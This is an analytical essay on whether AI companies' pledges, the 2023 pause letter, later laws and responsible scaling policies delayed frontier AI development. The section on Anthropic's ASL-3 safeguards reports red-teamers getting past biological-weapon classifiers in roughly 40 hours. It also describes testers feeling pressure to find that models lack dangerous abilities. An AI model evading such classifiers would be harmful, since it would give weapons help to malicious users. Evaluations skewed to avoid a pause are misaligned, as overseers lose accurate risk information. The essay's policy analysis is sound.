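Five days after the White House announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. Its members later set up a research fund and agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The forum doesn't limit what companies may train or when they may release it, so it didn't require members to slow down. It gave them a regular place to talk, which they had lacked in 2022.

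The commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies, among them xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below those levels, they promised "not to develop or deploy" it at all. Each company also had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025.

Unlike the other pledges made to governments, the Seoul promise could have stopped a training run. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, as several already did under their own scaling policies. By the deadline, most of the leading American developers had published frameworks, but xAI had published only a draft, and some other signatories had published nothing. No signatory announced before the end of 2025 that it had abandoned a model because of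 the promise. That could mean that no model came near the thresholds, or that the companies had set them too high to restrict development.

### Why the companies didn't slow down together

People usually explain the failure as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives this definition but disputes that it fits AI. Amodei thinks it does fit, at least in part. In a 2024 profile, reposted as *Prisoner’s dilemma*, he applied it to his decision to withhold Claude and complained that the market rewards companies for taking risks.

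In Grace's toy game, by contrast, each player's best move was to copy the other. Carlsmith reaches the same result with an example where two countries can build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if you build it first and 60% if your rival does. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and the survivors live under some mixture of the two countries' preferred orders.

| | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
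|---|---|---|
| You go slow | 10% risk, mixed order | 60% risk, rival's order |
| You rush | 50% risk, your order | 50% risk if you finish first, 60% if the rival does |

Suppose you value survival under your own order at 1, extinction at 0 and survival under the mixed order at *s*. If your rival rushes, going slow is worth at most 0.4 to you and finishing first is worth 0.5, so rushing is better if you expect to win. If your rival goes slow, rushing is worth 0.5 and going slow is worth 0.9 × *s*, so going slow is better when *s* is above about 0.56. Above that threshold, you therefore want to do whatever your rival does.

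Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Mutual restraint is stable once it exists, because neither side gains by breaking it. But each side has to trust the other to hold back, so people who keep predicting a race can help to cause one.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2022 looks more like a stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma Amodei named. In a prisoner's dilemma, the company should have released Claude as soon as it could. Instead, it waited only as long as no other company had launched.

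If restraint can be stable, the companies' leaders might have agreed to it. Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all warned about AI's dangers, and the essay *An easy coordination problem* asks what stopped them from agreeing to pause. A company can't easily see whether a competitor is training a model, and competition law makes firms wary of agreeing to limit their products. But companies can ask governments to help with both problems, so these practical obstacles better explain a delay in reaching an agreement than the lack of a serious attempt.

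Holden Karnofsky argues instead that several important players didn't want to slow down. In an interview recorded in July 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that some developers don't believe in the risks and others may accept them. He expects that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He compares the situation to being surrounded by tigers, and argues that someone who fights back against them hasn't defected in a prisoner's dilemma (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*).

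Carlsmith's numbers can be used to show how much a player's choice depends on its beliefs about risk. If its rival goes slow, a player who values the mixed order at 0.8 and thinks going slow would cut the risk to a fifth of the risk from rushing, as in the example, will prefer to go slow too only if it puts the risk from rushing above about 24%. A player who puts that risk at 5% will rush even if its rival goes slow. Carlsmith accepts that such players exist, so he and Karnofsky disagree less about the game than about how many players share their fears.

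Karnofsky has an obvious interest in his conclusion, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, as he points out. His argument is still plausible for the period up to 2025. Meta had the money and chips to compete, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly ridiculed fears of extinction. An agreement among the worried companies would have lasted only as long as their lead over Meta and others like it.

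But the argument doesn't show that restraint by the worried companies would have gained no time. Karnofsky expects that if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly, because fewer talented people would be working on it. He would welcome the slowdown but thinks the loss of influence would outweigh it. His claim also concerns what executives wanted at the time, which can change. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international system able to slow development, and that Altman had spoken of a need to slow.

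### An estimate in months

The months for which companies withheld their models don't translate directly into time bought. Nobody stopped training, so the main route to a delay is that the race began later than it would have. ChatGPT brought in money, staff and urgency, and this presumably raised the pace of progress. Call the pace before the race *v* and the pace during it *w*. If the race starts *m* months later, developers spend those *m* months at the slower pace and reach every later level of capability with a delay of

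time bought = *m* × (1 − *v*/*w*)

For Claude, *m* is about four months, from the end of July to the end of November 2022. Nobody knows how much the race increased the pace. Epoch AI's two trend lines give an upper limit of 87%, the difference between the earlier pace and the later one. That limit is generous, because reasoning models probably explain much of the increase.

| Increase in pace caused by the race | Time bought if Claude would certainly have started it | Time bought if the chance was one half |
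|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 months | 0.2 months |
| 25% | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |
| 50% | 1.3 months | 0.7 months |
| 87% | 1.9 months | 0.9 months |

An increase of 25% and an even chance seem reasonable guesses, and they imply that Anthropic's decision delayed later models by a little under two weeks. Amodei's "few months" may well be right as an estimate of how long the decision delayed the race. Those months could have been useful to safety researchers in themselves, but the delay to later models was much shorter.

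Caution delayed GPT-4's release by somewhere between zero and three and a half months. The race was already under way for most of that time, so an earlier release could have intensified it but not started it. If GPT-4's launch raised the pace of development by a further 10%, a three-month delay gained about a week. The joint pledges added no time, since no company is known to have postponed a training run because of them.

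Together these guesses come to about three weeks, and anything from zero to a little over two months would fit the evidence. The estimate assumes that Anthropic could have launched Claude by the end of July 2022, that nobody else would have started the race before ChatGPT did, and that developers didn't later make up the lost time. It leaves out any part that safety-minded people played in starting the race. The estimate would rise if internal documents from OpenAI or Google showed that a team had put off training a larger model in 2022 or 2023 for safety reasons.

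## The March 2023 pause letter and the laws that were meant to follow

The companies' restraint in 2022 applied to models they had already trained. In March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, safety advocates published an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months.

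The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every important developer, but they did not object to other AI research. If the developers didn't agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance. The signatories also wanted lawmakers to create new regulators, track large stocks of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research, all of which would take much longer than the six-month pause.

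The letter didn't define "more powerful". Outsiders couldn't have used training compute as the measure, because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret.

More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on the letter a week later, and the institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures. Early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. The heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed, but neither company made any of the 33 models that Epoch AI believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about half of GPT-4's compute. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who could have stopped work at the frontier, did not sign.

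### How the developers answered

An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Sam Altman denied this at an MIT event on 13 April. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, according to Gizmodo, and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. The mistake was understandable, because in February Morgan Stanley had concluded from Nvidia's chip sales that OpenAI was training GPT-5, as The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) notes.

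On 16 May Altman went further in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, which the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* records in full. When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he would pause for six months, Altman answered that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months. In June he said the company still needed new ideas before it could start.

The letter's six months ended on 22 September, and the six months in Altman's testimony ended in mid-November. So he rejected the pause while describing a schedule that already met its main condition, at least for GPT-5. Critics of the letter had predicted this.

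OpenAI's later releases are consistent with what Altman said, though he had reasons to calm the public and OpenAI could decide which model to call GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, took almost exactly as much compute as GPT-4. OpenAI's first much larger model, GPT-4.5, didn't appear until February 2025.

Altman also objected to the proposal itself. He told Hawley he wasn't sure whether, after six months, developers would pause for another six or make up some rules then. He preferred safety standards that a model must pass before training, however long that takes. The signatories wanted developers to write such standards during the pause, but they hadn't said what should happen if the standards weren't ready in time.

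Other executives objected that nobody could organise a pause, and Mollman (2023) collects several replies in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem and thought the organisers had meant to start a conversation. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said that nobody could plausibly implement a pause. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that year to warn about AI, thought the research would happen in China instead.

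### GPT-4's year at the top

For almost a year after GPT-4, no developer released a model that scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. No later model has led for as long as four months, and the median lead since then has been about seven weeks. Taken alone, these figures could give the false impression that developers had paused.

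They had not stopped releasing models. The table shows the main releases around the requested pause, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Models missing from Epoch's list of those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP probably used less, although Epoch can't be certain in every case.

| Release | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| May 2023 | Google's PaLM 2 | probably below 10²⁵ |
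| July 2023 | Anthropic's Claude 2 | probably below 10²⁵ |
| July 2023 | Meta's Llama 2 | probably below 10²⁵ |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi | probably below 10²⁵ |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| November 2023 | Inflection AI's Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| December 2023 | Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| March 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

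No model released between April and September 2023 was more powerful than GPT-4, so none of those releases broke the terms of the letter, but a lab could still have broken them by training a stronger model during those months. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is the obvious candidate, at about 2.4 times GPT-4's compute. That gap is only slightly larger than the likely error, since Epoch's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The first model that clearly exceeded GPT-4's compute was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, which used more than ten times as much.

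Google hasn't published when it began training Gemini Ultra. At its developer conference in May 2023, it said Gemini was still in training but didn't say which size it meant. If training had started after 22 September, Google would have had under eleven weeks to train, fine-tune and test its largest model. So Google very probably spent part of the requested pause training the kind of model the signatories wanted to stop.

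The best explanation for GPT-4's long lead is that OpenAI's rivals were already far behind when the letter was published. OpenAI had finished pre-training GPT-4 seven months earlier, in August 2022. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 with slightly less compute, on Epoch's estimate, while Gemini Ultra used more and didn't take the top place. This suggests that rivals mainly had to learn how to build such a model well. Nothing in their behaviour suggests that they slowed down. Anthropic released Claude 2 midway through the proposed six-month pause, and Google was developing Gemini.

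A shortage of chips partly explains why OpenAI didn't extend its own lead. Altman told the senators that OpenAI was so short of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, that "the less people use our products, the better". OpenAI needed the same chips to serve ChatGPT's users and to train new models. A training run more than ten times the size of GPT-4's also needed a kind of computing cluster that hardly existed in 2023. The database *Compute-intensive models* bases its estimate for Grok 3 on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

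OpenAI may also have doubted that a much larger model was worth building at the time. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) quotes Altman's view that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. Much larger models stayed rare long after the six months ended. In 2025, after GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people, Transformer published *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The request for a six-month pause probably wasn't what held back larger runs for two years.

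### What the signatories expected

For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly all the early ones from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Most of the conversations took place in April and early May 2023, early in the proposed six-month pause.

Almost none of the signatories who responded had much hope of a pause when they signed, and several didn't think six months was realistic or even the right request. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter, and another signatory hadn't read all of it. A large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe, and worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. They signed because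 they thought AI development was moving too fast, and wanted developers, regulators and the public to take notice.

The study is a student project without peer review, and three quarters of the people approached didn't reply, so it can't show what all 31,810 signatories believed. But the early signatories matter most, because their names gave the letter its credibility. If most of them doubted the demand or its prospects, executives had little reason to treat the letter as a threat that the AI profession would withhold its work or support.

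Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, softened its demand when Hawley questioned him. He said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to pause the release of products to something like 100 million people without outside review, but he wasn't sure that anyone needed to stop training GPT-5.

The organisers later described the letter in similar terms. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that he never expected an immediate pause. He said his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and that the response on that front overwhelmed him. Musk had said in June that he signed "for the record". Tegmark gave his account after the six months had passed without a pause, so he had an obvious reason to set a lower standard for success. The interviews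 partly support him, because the signatories reported low expectations much earlier.

One respondent, Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter had slowed the companies by giving them cover to be cautious. He admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have moved otherwise. His explanation is plausible, because an executive who already wants to delay a model can point to public concern when investors complain. But no executive is known to have used the letter this way in 2023.

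### From the letter to the law

If the letter was meant to start a political process, it is fairer to judge it by the laws that followed than by whether a six-month pause happened. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists Senate hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law among the events since March. In it, Marcus complains of "a lot of talk" and points out that no new laws had passed.

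Congress briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, which could have let a regulator hold up a training run for months. Altman supported the idea at the May hearing. He suggested that Congress define these models by training compute or, preferably, by dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Senator Peter Welch compared the proposed licence to the one needed to build a nuclear reactor, and Altman called the analogy great. Congress never created a regulator to issue such licences.

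By May 2025 Altman had changed his position. He told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew (2025). The hearing was about beating China, and Fortune (2025) reports that he warned against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI.

Abroad, the organisers put their hopes in the summit the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios beforehand that the British process was the best bet for slowing AI. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. But the governments set no limits on training and took no power to block a release. The summit's most lasting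 result was a set of public AI safety institutes, which test models with the companies' cooperation.

Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times GPT-4's compute, and to share the results of their safety tests, but they didn't have to wait for permission. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok 3, the earliest model above the reporting threshold on Epoch AI's list, came out the following month. The order may have covered part of its training, but having to report a run doesn't noticeably delay it.

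California's SB 1047 would have gone much further. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

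SB 1047 could have delayed a model, especially one whose developer was unsure about the risk. But the developer would have been the first to judge that risk, and careful companies already wrote safety plans. Even if Newsom had signed the bill, it seems more likely that it would have delayed an occasional model by weeks than slowed development generally.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. It sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, too late to slow anyone between 2022 and 2025.

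The EU's AI Act owes less to the letter than the other measures do, because the European Commission proposed it in 2021. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the final text. Epoch AI explains that the Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Their developers must test them, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

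These duties began on 2 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later. The Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Its enforcement powers include ordering a model off the European market, but even that wouldn't directly stop a company from training a model in the United States and selling it there first.

Italy's data protection authority came closer than any other regulator to stopping a frontier product in 2023. Its intervention led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks that spring. The authority used a privacy law years older than the letter, and people elsewhere went on using ChatGPT as before. China's government had more power to delay releases because companies needed its approval before offering a chatbot to the public. Aguirre cited this as proof that governments can slow releases if they want to. But Chinese developers were behind the leading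 American ones, so slowing them didn't delay the frontier.

### A wider debate and an organised opposition

Supporters of the letter can reply that laws take time and that the letter made stronger ones possible by changing what people could say in public. There is some evidence for the second claim. At the May hearing, Hawley asked the witnesses whether they supported the letter. Two weeks later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Axios concluded that the letter had helped normalize deep fears of AI, and Tegmark cited a poll in which two thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

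ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made AI a political subject before the letter appeared. Congress would very probably have called Altman to testify in 2023 without it, and polls taken afterward can't separate the letter's effect from that of the products. The letter probably had a narrower effect, adding a slowdown to the options that senators and journalists asked about.

The letter also antagonised some AI developers. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the organisers had implied that only they cared about humanity, and so had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. The more serious criticism, made by the policy researcher Anton Leicht in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), is that safety advocates pushed for binding rules too early. People felt the burdens of such rules at once, while the benefits depended on dangers that hadn't yet appeared.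 Opposition to SB 1047 united smaller technology companies and academics who favour open models, and most of them kept opposing the bill after Wiener had made concessions. Leicht expects them to organise faster against the next bill.

Leicht doubts that these campaigns had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. In his view, advocates had lost some trust over warnings that didn't come true, and smaller accidents would have drawn attention to the risks anyway. He concedes that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first. His evidence is also mainly about legislation. Companies that stood to lose from SB 1047 had reason to fight it whether or not anyone had published a letter 18 months earlier, so the opposition, like the hearings, owed little to the letter.

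California passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, less than a year after Leicht wrote, which partly counts against his pessimism. But Wiener got it passed by dropping the parts of SB 1047 that might have delayed a model.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a statement on superintelligence (the institute's own list dates it to 22 September). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This answers Altman's objection to the first letter, because the ban would end when these conditions are met rather than on a fixed date. The statement has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter. No leading developer is known to have changed its training plans in response by the end of 2025.

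### How much time this bought

When the letter was published, GPT-4 was about a year ahead of its rivals, judging by released models, so a six-month pause would have been shorter than its lead. But the pause gained no time, because OpenAI was not about to train GPT-5 and could observe the pause without changing its plans. If OpenAI had been about to start training, stopping for six months could have delayed the frontier by up to six months, before any catch-up.

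The letter therefore probably had no direct effect on training. The main reason to allow for some effect is Reiner's suggestion that it gave cautious executives some cover. Complying with the new rules could also have taken up some staff time at the companies. If there is a 10% chance that the letter and the rules together delayed the next generation of models by a month, the expected delay is about three days.

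A delay of several months doesn't fit well with Altman's statements or the work on Gemini, but a delay of a few weeks could have gone unnoticed. A reasonable estimate is that the letter and the laws together delayed frontier AI by zero to one month up to the end of 2025, with a best guess of a few days.

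## Promises to pause if models became dangerous

The pause letter asked developers to stop immediately, whatever their models could do. On 19 September 2023, three days before the requested six months would have ended, Anthropic made a conditional-pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It would keep building more capable models until one needed safeguards the company didn't have, then stop until it had them. Karnofsky recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he and METR developed and promoted the idea in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies within eight months of Anthropic's.

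Promises to pause were appealing partly because people could support them without agreeing on how dangerous AI was. An executive who thought the models of 2023 were harmless could still promise to stop if later ones turned out to be dangerous.

### How a conditional pause works

Anthropic (2023) aimed its first version at catastrophes that a model causes directly, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and attached safeguards to each. The procedure had four steps:

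1. Set a capability threshold. A model counted as ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines or textbooks do, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*.
2. Test for it. Anthropic would test its models whenever their effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute away from danger.
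3. Require safeguards. An ASL-3 model needed stronger protection against theft, and it had to withstand expert testers trying to get dangerous help from it.
4. Halt if the safeguards are missing. Anthropic announced that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures.

Suppose a model reaches the threshold in month *M* and the safeguards are ready in month *S*. The company then has to wait for

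delay = max(0, *S* − *M*)

Suppose a company promises to pause if its model becomes dangerous before adequate safeguards are ready. If the model reaches that point in March and the safeguards are ready in June, the company waits three months, but it doesn't wait at all if they were ready in February. A conditional-pause commitment can therefore make models safer without delaying them, and a company that prepares well should expect no delay.

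A company can also avoid the delay by lowering its safeguard requirements or by concluding that the model hasn't reached the threshold. Either decision may be correct, but the company makes it with a launch pending, and outsiders can rarely check it.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did, but they differ in what has to stop and when.

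| Developer, first version | What stops a release | What stops development | Exception for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | safeguards missing for the model's level | the same | October 2024: may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | risk still "High" after safeguards | risk still "Critical" after safeguards | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
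| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | safeguards missing at a "critical capability level" | a possible hold, or more tests instead | February 2025: may make its own adoption depend on what other developers adopt |

OpenAI set the highest threshold for stopping development. Its researchers could keep improving a model rated High as long as they didn't release it, and only a rating of Critical would interrupt their work. OpenAI first reported a Critical model in 2026. Google DeepMind kept the most discretion, since it could respond to a warning by testing more precisely.

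Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added exceptions to their policies that depended on what rivals did. To use its exception, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind set no comparable conditions.

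Such an exception gives up less time than it seems to, because a leader's pause no longer delays the frontier once a rival has caught up. But the phrase "about to" weakens Anthropic's clause, because it lets the company resume on a forecast that a rival will catch up, before the rival has done so. Developers know little about each other's unreleased models, so that forecast could be wrong.

### Triggers that came close before 2026

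No developer is known to have stopped a training run before 2026 because its policy required it. When models approached a threshold, developers had safeguards ready. OpenAI first treated a product as having High capability in biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, and switched on the extra safeguards the same day. Google DeepMind reported in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early warning about help with weapons of mass destruction, and released the model with added protections.

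OpenAI did postpone one open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and modify. On 11 July 2025, Sam Altman delayed its release, planned for the following week, because the company wanted more safety tests. It came out on 5 August, about three weeks late. OpenAI used part of the time to retrain the model as an attacker might, and concluded that it still fell short of High. But the model was weaker than products OpenAI already sold, so the delay didn't slow frontier AI.

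### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's case is better documented because the company publishes a log of its policy changes and Karnofsky has described the work as an insider. He began advising on the RSP about a year after Anthropic adopted it and joined the company full-time in January 2025.

The policy had already changed by then. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic removed one of the two original triggers for ASL-3. A model with a limited ability to act on its own would now prompt more tests instead of stronger safeguards, which the company had decided weren't needed at that level of ability. It also doubled the longest allowed gap between tests to six months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest tests had been three days late, that some had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and that one group hadn't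 been designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better tracking.

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) before its models reached the level below. On 14 May it reduced the range of insider threats that the ASL-3 security standard covered. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

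Anthropic called the May change minor. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting help with biological weapons, and that they were more likely to get it by tricking the model than by stealing it. It also said that few employees could have stolen the model. These arguments are sensible, but Anthropic could have made them in October 2024, when it rewrote the same standard.

According to Karnofsky, some people at Anthropic believed the security standard was meant to stop even skilled technical staff with authorised access from stealing the model, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard required less, and he thinks the company probably met that lower requirement without its main new security measure. If the first group had read the policy correctly, Anthropic met its own condition for a pause in May 2025. It could have held back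 Claude Opus 4 until the security was good enough, but it changed the requirement and launched the model.

#### What Anthropic built

The most substantial result was a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky writes that researchers prioritized this work largely because of the RSP. Much of the effort went into getting the whole company to cooperate. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the product and keep their running costs low, other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and the companies that resell Claude had to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its safeguards as robust without something like the RSP, though he isn't sure that the goal deserved so much effort.

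Oliver Habryka, replying to the post, doubts that the robustness matters much. He estimated that anyone could trick any current model into answering a given question with about ten hours' work, a trivial delay for somebody trying to build a biological weapon. Others pointed out that one test he cited involved a chemical weapon that Anthropic had explicitly left outside the classifiers' scope at launch. A member of the team behind that test said they later found a general way around the biological filters in about 40 hours, and that it had since been patched. The classifiers therefore made misuse harder, but a few capable people could still get past them for a time.

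For security, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave its systems. A frontier model is a very large file, so a thief who can copy it only slowly is easier to catch. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that the focus on model theft took attention away from ordinary security across the company.

#### Whether the launch moved

Anthropic hasn't published an earlier planned date for Claude Opus 4. It described its planned safeguards in October 2024, seven months before the launch, and later said it had put them in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". This suggests the work ran alongside the model's development and caused little or no delay. The launch may still have slipped by a few weeks while staff finished the classifiers, and the public would have no way to detect a delay that short.

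Any delay to the launch probably didn't slow progress at the frontier, because Anthropic wasn't in the lead. In November 2025, its best model was still more than three months of progress behind the trend line on Epoch AI's index.

### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the old policy had bound the company "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but this description omits the exception for rivals that Anthropic had added in 2024. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strict safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities are now among the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own.

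One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that the tests don't settle whether a model is dangerous. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing a test on paper is very different from making a weapon, so it couldn't show that the risk was high either, which left the models in a grey zone. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Karnofsky notes that nine months after switching on the ASL-3 safeguards, the company still had no compelling evidence that they had been necessary.

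In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, a threshold that has its own safeguards. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than it liked.

The political climate was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that a company reaching a threshold could show its evidence to governments and persuade them to act. By 2026, governments cared more about competitiveness, and Anthropic thought ambiguous evidence was unlikely to change their minds.

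No company could build the safeguards for the higher levels on its own. People generally understood these safeguards to include protecting a model from the best-resourced state hackers. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security of that standard "currently not possible" and expected it to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it by a similar amount.

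The third reason is the strongest, but it wasn't new. Habryka says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that they could not meet this security standard, and that nearly all of them dismissed him. Karnofsky acknowledges that the political reason wasn't new either.

Ambiguous test results are a more general problem, because they affect any promise that depends on a test. A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold needs a rule for what to do in the meantime. From October 2024, the RSP required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold, or else add the safeguards. Anthropic followed this rule for ASL-3, where it could do so without pausing. For higher levels, the rule would have meant pausing on ambiguous evidence, and the company dropped it.

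A critic can reply that caution is most valuable when a catastrophe is uncertain. But Karnofsky expects that a company that stopped alone, without strong evidence, would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. This is a good objection to a pause meant to warn others. It is a weaker objection to a pause meant to keep the company itself from building something dangerous, though it still matters because rivals would go on building it.

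Karnofsky also says that under the old promise, everyone at Anthropic knew the company would have to stop if it declared a model over one of the higher thresholds. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. A promised halt severe enough to buy real time therefore gives testers a strong motive not to trigger it.

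#### What the current policy still promises

Anthropic has revised version 3.0 four times, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It now reports on its models' risks every three to six months and publishes a roadmap of safety goals, on which it grades itself. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic has met some of them. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that by 6 October it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological classifiers, almost three months ahead of schedule.

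Anthropic still promises in writing to pause under certain conditions. If it has built a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will stop waiting if it loses its lead. This commits Anthropic to give up its lead in the one situation where a company acting alone can delay the frontier. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are worse.

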